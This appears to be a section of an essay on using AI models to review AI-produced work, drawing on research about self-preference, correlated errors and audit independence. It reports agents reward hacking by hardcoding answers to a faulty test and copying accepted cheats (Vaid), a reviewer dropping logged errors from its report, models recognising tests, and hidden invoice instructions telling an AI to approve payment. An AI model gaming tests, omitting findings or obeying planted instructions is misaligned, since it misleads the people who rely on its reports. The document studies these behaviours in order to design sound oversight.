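Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model in words that it had written the code had little effect, typically less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. This is fairly close to Chae and colleagues' result, since half a point is 5% of that scale's range and their shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7%. The position of the work in the conversation had a much larger effect than either. However, the tests were short and did not cover agents that work for hours.

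*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a similar gap in how models correct errors. Tsui planted the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's own reply, then let the model continue. If a model reached the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the mistake was in the user's message, but in only 28 when it was in its own reply, its success rate would have dropped by 65%. Across 14 models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, the average drop was 64.5%.

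The likely cause is that the examples used to train such models rarely show anyone correcting themselves. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the gap by 89%, which suggests a habit that developers can change rather than something like pride. Tsui's experiment can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of the speaker's role, since a model may correct users more readily because its job is to respond to them.

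### Hiding the author and starting a new session

Chae and colleagues' results are a good reason to leave out labels such as "your own work", and doing so has no drawback. Disguising the wording is less attractive, because replacing words with synonyms reduced self-preference in Mahbub and Feng's study but did not eliminate it. The reviewer still tends to approve a conclusion it would have reached itself. Changing words in accounts or computer code can also introduce errors.

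The evidence is stronger for starting a new session, with the work in the user's message and none of the earlier conversation. This removes the cue that led to the leniency Khullar and colleagues measured, and they consider the failure relatively easy to avoid this way. The developer loses some convenience and pays for the reviewer to process the work again.

Song (2026) tested new sessions directly in *Cross-Context Review*, with less encouraging results. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The score rewarded finding errors and penalized false alarms. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in the original session 21.7%. The new session was clearly better than the second review, but its advantage over the single review could easily be chance.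 Song had earlier reported a clear advantage over the single review, but withdrew that conclusion after finding that the records of one run were unreliable.

The experiment may understate the benefit of reviewing in a new session, because the planted errors were not the model's own, and Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient toward work they had actually produced. The experiment was also small and used only one model. Still, the new-session reviews found only 27% of the planted errors, so the old conversation did not cause most of the reviewer's failures.

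Tsui's results for natural errors support the same conclusion. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, this time as part of a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models probably lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest, and a new session with the same model does not add knowledge.

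## Whether a second model catches the first model's errors

A second model from another developer may contain knowledge the first one lacks, and there is no reason to expect it to favor the first one's draft. But if both models use the same wrong rule for when a sale counts, the second will still approve Marlow's December entry. How much the second model helps therefore depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed.

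### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically why separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) measured how often this happens.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. After each program had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a well-tested program from an earlier study.

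Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times, based on the researchers' test statistic. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed in all of them too, when chance would have produced less than one shared failure on average.

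Some of the shared failures came from ordinary gaps in knowledge among programmers who had no reason to be lenient about one another's work. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees.

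Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of combining separately written programs, and some of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually, that 200 trial cases were too few, and that their own, more disciplined experiments had found few shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the students had already tested their programs before the 200 cases, and that the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also found no sign that UCLA's most recent experiment had tested independence. It had counted identical faults in the code, but two different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input.

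A later NASA study of 20 programs reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, and its team included one of their critics. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. The critics could still be right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, and Knight and Leveson asked for controlled experiments to test this. They had claimed only that failures were not independent for the one problem they studied, not that extra versions are useless.

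According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the question matters again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, and people have started experimenting with them.

### Why agreement between models says little

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If each were right only half the time, they would agree on 50%. Two models can therefore agree often because both are accurate, even if they share no blind spots.

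Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing measure that corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two 90% models matched on 91% of questions, the result would be (91 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.5. Zero means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means complete overlap. Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice.

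*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

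Anyone who has one model check another should find it useful to know how often the two give the same wrong answer. When they do, the review alerts nobody to the error. If their wrong answers differ, the reviewer will probably object, and somebody may take another look even though the objection is based on a wrong answer.

Both research teams found that shared errors distort reviews. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

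Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test, while Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%. After adjusting for accuracy, the researchers found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. So having a different model judge the work does not fully remove this bias.

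### Whether a different developer helps

A natural remedy is to choose a reviewer from a different developer. In Kim and colleagues' larger data set, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and sharing a base architecture added about 8 points. In their smaller data set, sharing a company added only 2 points.

More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was about 5 points higher in the larger data set and 13 points higher in the smaller one. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, which suggests that the trend isn't just a result of better models missing mainly hard questions.

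As models improve, they make fewer errors, but the errors that remain are more likely to be ones that other models also make. This is a problem for anyone planning to use AI to review AI work.

Newer models also share many errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of subjects, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 within a developer's family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the two averages were nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.38.

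Asking the same model twice is probably worse than asking two models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Errors were not clearly more alike between models from the same family than between other models.

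Shared training data is a plausible cause, but it is hard to isolate, and Kim and colleagues had to use stand-ins such as the company and the base architecture. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) offers a hint from text classification, where RoBERTa, a model with a different design from the rest, shared fewer errors with them. Still, RoBERTa and another model both got about a quarter of the documents wrong that at least one of them got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, that share would have been about 13% in one of the tasks, so RoBERTa's errors were far from independent of the other models' errors.

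### Why a lower correlation may not help much

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same true and false statements, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. They read each model's verdicts from its internal activity, not its written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers used another method to read the internal activity, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

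The earlier formula for shared misses shows why. If each checker misses 20% of errors and the correlation is 0.36, 9.8% of errors get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and using checkers that each miss 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Somewhat better checkers can therefore reduce shared misses more than somewhat more independent ones.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models about each statement and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. But the check misses a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. If both reviewers wrongly accept that Marlow's December sale belongs in December, they will also reject the claim that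 it belongs in January.

Larger panels run into the same limits. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine votes with that correlation are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

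A majority vote also discards some correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was correct on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In a review, one objection can be enough to stop the work, so the majority doesn't have to be right. But someone then has to decide which of the many objections are correct.

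The average correlation can also hide errors that every reviewer misses. Suppose there are four errors, and three reviewers each miss two of them. If A misses errors 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 1 and 4, then all three miss error 1. If C misses 2 and 3 instead, at least one reviewer catches each error. In both cases, each pair of reviewers shares exactly one miss, so comparing them two at a time would not reveal the difference.

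AI models seem to all fail on the same problem more often than the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Chen gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about half that many or fewer. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number.

Human checkers also share errors, but perhaps fewer than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast real events. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A second accountant could therefore catch a larger share of the first accountant's errors than a second model would catch of the first model's, even if the second model is better than the second accountant individually.

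### Reviewing the same work with different models

These studies mostly used questions with known answers. Reviewing finished work is closer to auditing, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested it by extending the earlier experiment with 150 planted errors. In that earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed material it had written. Song compared its reviews in a new session with reviews by three models from other developers. The table shows the results when reviewers received the work without the original request.

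| Reviewer | Share of planted errors found | Share of reported problems that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |

The other reported problems counted as false alarms, although some may have been real errors that Song had not planted. GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude but raised more false alarms per error found, and its combined score was not significantly better than Claude's. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, found fewer errors in Claude's work than Claude itself did.

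Song roughly classified the outside reviewers' false alarms and attributed about 9% of them to gaps in the reviewers' own knowledge. In most of those cases, the reviewer said a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because the reviewer did not know about it.

Claude did better than the outside models on code and worse on documents. With the same instructions, its combined score on code was 40.7%, against 29.8% for GPT-5.4. On documents, it scored 24.5%, against 40.7% for GPT-5.4. The author model may understand its own code better, as the CPA who wrote Marlow's ledger knows where everything is, but Song did not test this explanation.

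Using two different models as reviewers looked more promising. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. The mixed pair may have beaten the two Claude reviews just because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. The results are also noisy, since Claude found 56 errors in one round of reviews and 29 in another. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and Song did not check its accuracy by hand.

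### When the outsider is the weaker model

A weaker outside reviewer can do more harm than good. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer could read a draft but not run it, and had to submit a final program, either unchanged or rewritten.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
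|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's errors than Claude did, and it broke 13 programs that had worked. Claude was therefore a significantly better reviewer of its own work than GPT-5.5 was. GPT-5.5 also fixed most of its own wrong drafts, so self-review can be quite useful when a model has made errors it can find.

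Part of the damage came from the experiment's rules, which required the reviewer to submit a program and so allowed it to ruin a good one. An auditor who doubts the December order asks about it instead of rewriting the ledger. A reviewer that only reported its concerns would have left those 13 programs intact, though it would still have raised false alarms about them. Because the study used only two models, it also can't separate the benefit of a different reviewer from the benefit of a stronger one.

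Neither experiment used financial records. To find the December error, a reviewer has to compare the ledger with a dispatch note, and a model that is good at finding bugs by reading code may not be as good at that.

### Picking up the author's habits

An agent that had no part in another agent's misconduct can still copy it after seeing it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents in total. The agents had to write programs to pass a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned whatever answer the faulty test expected.

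Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Other models were also susceptible, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

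In one experiment, a separate agent running the same model reviewed the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as a kind of permission, and that any cheat in the record, even a rejected one, shows agents how to pass the test. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

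Something similar could happen at an audit firm. If a junior auditor reads last year's file and sees that a partner accepted a sale dated before delivery, she learns one way to treat such sales and learns that this treatment passes review.

The agents that copied the cheat were writing their own programs, not reviewing anyone else's, so Vaid's results do not show that reading about cheating makes a reviewer more lenient. The reviewer in Vaid's experiment was very strict. The risk is greater when the same agent both reviews and produces work, as in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, where each reviewer submitted the final program.

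The habit of cheating depended heavily on the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat.

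## How to arrange automated review of AI-produced work

Suppose a chain of kitchen stores that sells Marlow's cabinets has an AI agent record 10,000 supplier invoices. The agent chooses an account code for each invoice and posts an entry in the ledger. It makes 200 errors, mostly wrong codes and wrong months, but also a few duplicate entries. A reviewer model then checks the entries, and the chain's finance manager has to decide whether to rely on the ledger.

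### What a second reviewer adds

If the reviewer misses 30% of the errors, 60 of the 200 remain. The manager could add a second reviewer that also misses 30%, and have a bookkeeper correct any error either one finds. The number of errors left then depends on how correlated the two reviewers' misses are. The earlier formula for shared misses gives these results.

| Correlation between misses | Share of errors both miss | Errors left |
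|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 18 |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 26 |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 43 |

If the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, the second finds 42 of the 60 errors the first left, leaving 18. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, the second finds only 17 of the 60, though it is just as good on its own. Chen's average correlations for newer models were roughly 0.4 to 0.5, so the manager can't count on getting down to 18. Running the same model twice could be worse. At a correlation of 0.9, two reviews would leave 56 errors, compared with 60 after one.

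The reviewers will also flag some of the 9,800 correct entries. If each flags 2% of them, the bookkeeper has up to 392 false alarms to sort from the real errors. At five minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work.

### Redoing a random sample by hand

The manager does not know that the agent made 200 errors, so she cannot calculate how many are left. She can estimate the number by having the bookkeeper redo a random sample of entries after the review. The bookkeeper should work from the original invoices and choose her own codes before she sees the agent's, because seeing the agent's codes first may influence how she reads the invoices.

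If the bookkeeper redoes 300 entries and finds no errors, the manager can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%. If 1% of all entries were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a sample with no errors is 3 divided by the sample size. If the bookkeeper finds one error in the 300 entries, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

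An error rate of 1% would still mean 100 errors in a ledger of 10,000 entries. A clean sample shows that the review caught some of the errors, because if all 200 were still in the ledger, the bookkeeper would have only a 0.2% chance of finding none. But she can't tell from it whether the second reviewer was worth having, because she would find no errors 58% of the time if 18 were left and 27% of the time if 43 were left. To lower the limit from 1% to 0.3%, she would have to redo about 1,000 entries without finding an error.

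This method counts a wrong code on a $60 delivery charge the same as one on a $200,000 order of ovens. The manager can deal with that by having the bookkeeper check all the largest invoices and a random sample of the rest.

A sample of entries also can't reveal an invoice that the agent never posted. AI reviewers seem to have trouble with omissions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. To find a missing invoice, the bookkeeper has to start outside the ledger, for example from delivery records or a supplier's list of unpaid bills, and look for the matching entry.

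### A reviewer that wrote neither the work nor its tests

A company could treat all copies of a model as one party, just as the AICPA treats an audit firm as one party. A vendor can easily get around this by selling a bookkeeping agent and an audit agent that are the same model with different instructions. Different names don't show that the agents are different models, so the buyer has to ask which model and version each one runs on. The buyer also has to ask whether the audit agent sees the bookkeeping agent's conversation.

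The reviewer should always start in a new session, since that is easy and avoids the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured. The case for always using a different model is less clear, because Claude reviewed its own programs better than GPT-5.5 did in Xiang and colleagues' experiment. A company can test its reviewer models, whereas investors cannot test an auditor, so it has less need for a flat ban on self-review like the SEC's.

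The rule should also cover the tests. Suppose the chain's policy is to include shipping in the cost of an oven, but the agent treats it as an office expense. If the agent also writes the tests, one of them will probably require the office-expense code for shipping, and every wrong entry will pass. Someone else should write the tests from the company's policy, preferably before the agent starts, and the agent should not be able to change them.

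### Giving the reviewer the original documents

Suppose the agent misreads an invoice for $15,400 as $1,540, posts the wrong amount and repeats it in its summary. A reviewer that receives only the entry and the summary will find that they match. To catch the error, the reviewer needs the supplier's original invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record, and it should fetch them itself from a system the author agent cannot change. Wirecard's auditor lacked such direct evidence.

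This rule works well for automated review, and a model can follow it more fully than a person can. Human auditors test samples partly because opening every invoice would take too long, but a model can open every one, even if there are 10,000, though the company pays for the extra computing. The reviewing model may still misread the same smudged figure as the model that did the work, and a dishonest supplier can hide instructions in an invoice for any AI reading it to approve the payment. Checking the invoice against the purchase order and delivery record gives some protection against both problems.

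The author agent's explanations are harder to deal with because they may help the reviewer understand an unusual entry, but they also supply a reason to accept it. One solution is for the reviewer to record its own view of the entry before reading the explanation. In the lawsuit experiments, people were less biased if they learned which side they were on only after reading the file. A simple experiment could test whether the order matters as much for models.

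### Reporting errors without fixing them

If a reviewer corrects a wrong code itself, it has written that entry and nobody has checked it. If it corrects 140 entries and gets 5% of them wrong, it makes seven errors that it is poorly placed to find. It may also make correct entries wrong, as GPT-5.5 did with some of Claude's programs.

It is safer for the reviewer to list each suspected error with the document that shows it. The author agent or the bookkeeper then corrects the entry and returns it for review. Auditors already work similarly when they propose corrections for management to approve. This process takes longer. It also adds little protection if the author agent accepts every suggestion, so the bookkeeper should decide when the amounts are large.

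The list also has to be complete. A human auditor may leave out an error for fear of losing the client, and a model can leave one out even without that motive. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI system that keeps a log while it investigates a scientific paper and then writes a review. The researchers tested it on 115 papers with one planted error each, and its reviews mentioned the error for 27% of the papers. In some of the failures, the system had logged the error but left it out of the review. Such omissions are easier to fix in a model than in a human auditor, because the company can keep the model's log and have a simple program check that every suspected error in it reaches the final list.

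### A person who answers for the result

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, holds people responsible for audits that use AI. Board Agenda's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026) quotes Mark Babington, an FRC executive director: "it is people – the firms and responsible individuals – who are accountable". For the invoices, the obvious person to hold accountable is the finance manager.

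She can't read 10,000 entries. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) allows for this when an agent does the work. A person using a simpler tool prompts each action and reviews it as appropriate, but a person using an agent may set the goal and then review its work only at certain control points. For the invoices, sensible points would be when the reviewers deliver their lists of errors and just before the entries become final.

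The manager must also be able to tell a good result from a bad one. According to Kingsley Napley (2026), a law firm that summarized the FRC's guidance, reviewers of AI output must be competent to identify deficiencies and must watch for automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. The AICPA lets Ruth Marlow oversee accounts she could not have drafted, but a licensed accountant drafts them and shares the responsibility, whereas the finance manager has only the agents.

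It is hard to predict how much work this would be. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) looked at about 7,000 AI checks of information in 200 applications. On average, 76% of the checks needed no human involvement, because they were correct or wrong in an obvious way, such as a misplaced digit. At that rate, 10,000 invoices with one check each would leave 2,400 for a human reviewer, who would not know in advance which ones they were because she can only tell that a check is correct by looking into it.

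This rule probably transfers worst. The manager can answer for the choice of reviewer, the random sample and the handling of suspected errors, but she cannot vouch for each entry. A signature implying that she could would mislead the chain's lenders.

### Planting errors to measure the reviewer

The company can estimate what share of errors its reviewer catches by planting errors in a copy of the ledger. Suppose it changes 50 entries and the reviewer finds 35 of them, or 70%. With so few planted errors, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 56% to 81%. If the reviewer also finds 140 real errors, the best estimate is that these are 70% of a total of 200, so 60 remain.

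That estimate depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones. If the planted errors are easier to find and the reviewer finds 90% of them, the manager will estimate a total of about 156 errors and think only 16 remain.

Detection rates vary a lot with the type of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers. One system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, found 53% of the numerical errors but only 9% of the faulty citations. Most reviewers also found blatant errors more often than subtle ones. The manager would therefore learn little about a particular kind of mistake from a single average, so she should ask for separate rates for wrong codes, wrong months and duplicates.

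The company should also consider who invents the errors. In Song's experiment, the model that had produced the material also planted the errors in it. A model can deliberately plant only what it classifies as an error. If it wrongly codes shipping as an office expense, it would never plant that code as an error, and it might plant the correct code instead. It is better to use errors that people found in previous years' ledgers, though these leave out whatever those people missed.

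Reviewers cannot find some planted errors from the documents they receive. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of how well models verify financial statements, removed such cases instead of counting them as misses. It also included 43 sets of statements with no planted errors. Without error-free material, a reviewer that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many accompanied the best system's 71 catches.

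Planted errors can also show how much two reviewers' misses overlap. Suppose the company plants 100 errors and each reviewer misses 30. Nine shared misses would mean that their misses are unrelated, while 22 would mean a correlation of about 0.6. The manager could use this to choose between two candidates for second reviewer. In Litvak's test, pooling all the systems raised the catch from 71 to 93, so some combinations of reviewers are worth using.

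### What a model has to lose

Auditors can lose their fees, license or reputation. A reviewer model has none of these, so neither the penalties that keep auditors careful nor a client's threat to hire someone else would affect it. Gujarat's reform of auditors' pay has no direct equivalent for such a model.

But the people who choose the reviewer still have incentives. A finance manager who wants to close the books early may prefer a reviewer that raises few objections. A vendor that sells both the author agent and the reviewer looks better when the reviewer finds little wrong. The lesson from Gujarat about who picks the auditor still applies, so a lender should ask who picked the reviewer model and on what evidence.

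Models also allow tests that nobody could run on accountants, who remember which ledgers they kept. The company can have a reviewer check the same invoices a hundred times, with no memory of earlier runs, and change only whether the entries are marked as the reviewer's own work.

A reviewer model tested with planted errors may recognize the test and might then be more careful than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Copying one reviewer model across 500 companies also means that a gap in its knowledge affects all of them, while 500 accountants would at least have different gaps.

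### When a program can do the checking

The strongest objection to separating the writer from the reviewer is that authorship hardly matters when a check is mechanical. If a program adds up the lines of an invoice and compares the sum with the total, the result is the same whoever runs it. Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step of a mathematical proof, is a much more powerful example. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, even if the model that wrote the proof also ran the checker.

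The objection is right about a large part of the work. Suppose 90 of the 200 invoice errors are duplicates, wrong totals and dates that don't match the delivery record. A program can find all of them, which leaves 110 errors for the two reviewers to look for. At a correlation of 0.6, together they miss 24 errors instead of 43. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 without the program would help slightly less, because they would still miss 26.

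Somebody still has to check that the program tests the right thing. A Lean proof begins with a formal statement of the claim, and an author can prove a statement that differs from the one people wanted. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists ways that an AI's translation into formal language can go wrong, such as leaving out an assumption, reversing an implication or substituting a different claim that is easier to prove.

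The kind of number matters too, as *AIProver* (2026) warns in its instructions to models. Subtracting b from a and then adding b gives a if the numbers are whole numbers that can be negative. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 minus 5 is 0, and adding 5 gives 5 instead of 3. Lean would accept both versions as well-formed statements, though only the one that allows negative numbers is true.

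Models can overlook such mistakes in their own statements. *AI4SLT* (2026), which used AI to formalize part of the theory of machine learning, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The AI kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites. A person eventually showed with counterexamples that the statements were false. The paper recommends that a person review every statement before the AI tries to prove it.

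In those cases, the missing proofs were at least a warning. When a statement is true but isn't the one people wanted, the proof succeeds and there is no warning. *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems for AI, guards against one version of this by checking that the theorem in the finished proof exactly matches the theorem in the problem. This stops an author from quietly changing the question, but it doesn't help if the original formal statement was wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) classifies defects in published problem sets, including problems that were ambiguous or false before anyone translated them into Lean.

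A program can confirm that every shipping charge on a set of invoices has the office-expense code, but not that this is the right code. It may also pass a wrong method that produces the right number. *MBABench* (2026), which tests agents on finance spreadsheets, describes an agent that used a faulty method but reached the expected value because the quarterly figures were close together. A program that compared only the final values would have passed it. The benchmark therefore also uses an AI judge, whose verdicts were 92% accurate against 408 expert annotations.

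Mechanical checks can raise false alarms too. *FinVerBench* includes a rule-based checker that finds every planted error its rules cover but cannot distinguish those errors from the ordinary irregularities in real companies' figures.

Someone also has to decide which checks to leave to a program. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) uses the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. When the researchers asked models to divide rules between a program and an AI judge, some sent too much to the program and missed violations, while others sent too much to the judge and raised the cost. So the model that wrote the work should not decide alone which parts a program can check.

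Mechanical checking therefore narrows a separate reviewer's job but doesn't eliminate it. A theorem may take one line to state and hundreds of pages to prove. If a checker like Lean verifies the proof, the reviewer can spend all her time on the statement. For the invoices, she can concentrate on the chain's coding policy and the entries that require judgment.

### When client and auditor use the same model

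*AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that companies now use AI for the financial estimates and judgments that external auditors review. Auditors use it too. The Irish Times (2026), in *AI asked 'better questions' than KPMG accountants*, reports that KPMG used AI to review the financial statements of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized UK-listed companies. KPMG thought the AI asked better questions than its accountants about some of the client's finances, but people still had to step in.

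Suppose Ruth Marlow asks a model whether the builder will pay the $60,000 he owes. Its output is that he probably will, because he has paid late before but always in full. Her auditor gives the same model the same payment history and gets the same answer. She and her auditor now agree, but both are relying on a single judgment by the model, even though the auditor wrote none of the accounts and may meet every independence rule.

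Accounting bodies have started to write about AI and independence, though mostly about the audit firm's own tools and services. In June 2026, the Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies, which represents UK and Irish accountants, published a *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* that covers autonomous agents as well as chatbots. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* mentions that the statement includes a self-review threat from AI systems the audit firm was involved in creating. That would apply to an auditor whose firm built the tool behind Marlow's estimates. It applies less well if Marlow and the auditor both rent a model from an outside developer, because neither supplied the judgment.

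In November 2026, the FRC added guidance on technology and auditor independence (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). The guidance warns that sharing AI-derived insights with an audit client can threaten independence, though it does not ban AI (Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*). For instance, if the auditor's software predicts which customers will pay and Marlow uses the predictions in its accounts, the auditor would later be checking her own software's output. The FRC also warned firms not to exaggerate what their AI can do in order to sell clients other services (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*).

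Rules on shared models may take a while. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, has been planning non-binding guidance on technology that would cover the certification and monitoring of tools (IAASB, 2026). In the US, the PCAOB has asked for comments on how to update its standards for AI, according to CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*.

An auditor can ask which model the client used and choose a different one, though she may not know which models her own colleagues use. ICAEW's *Artificial intelligence in audit work managing the risks* warns that staff who use AI at home may bring it into audits without permission, and says it expects every firm to have a policy. A different model may also make the same mistake, so evidence that neither model was given is more useful. For example, if a builder who owes the client money pays in February, before the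 auditor signs, she doesn't need a forecast of whether he will pay.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report*. In that part, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, was unlikely as of July 2026. The report covers Anthropic's own models and includes Claude's review of the assessment, so METR provided the outside check.

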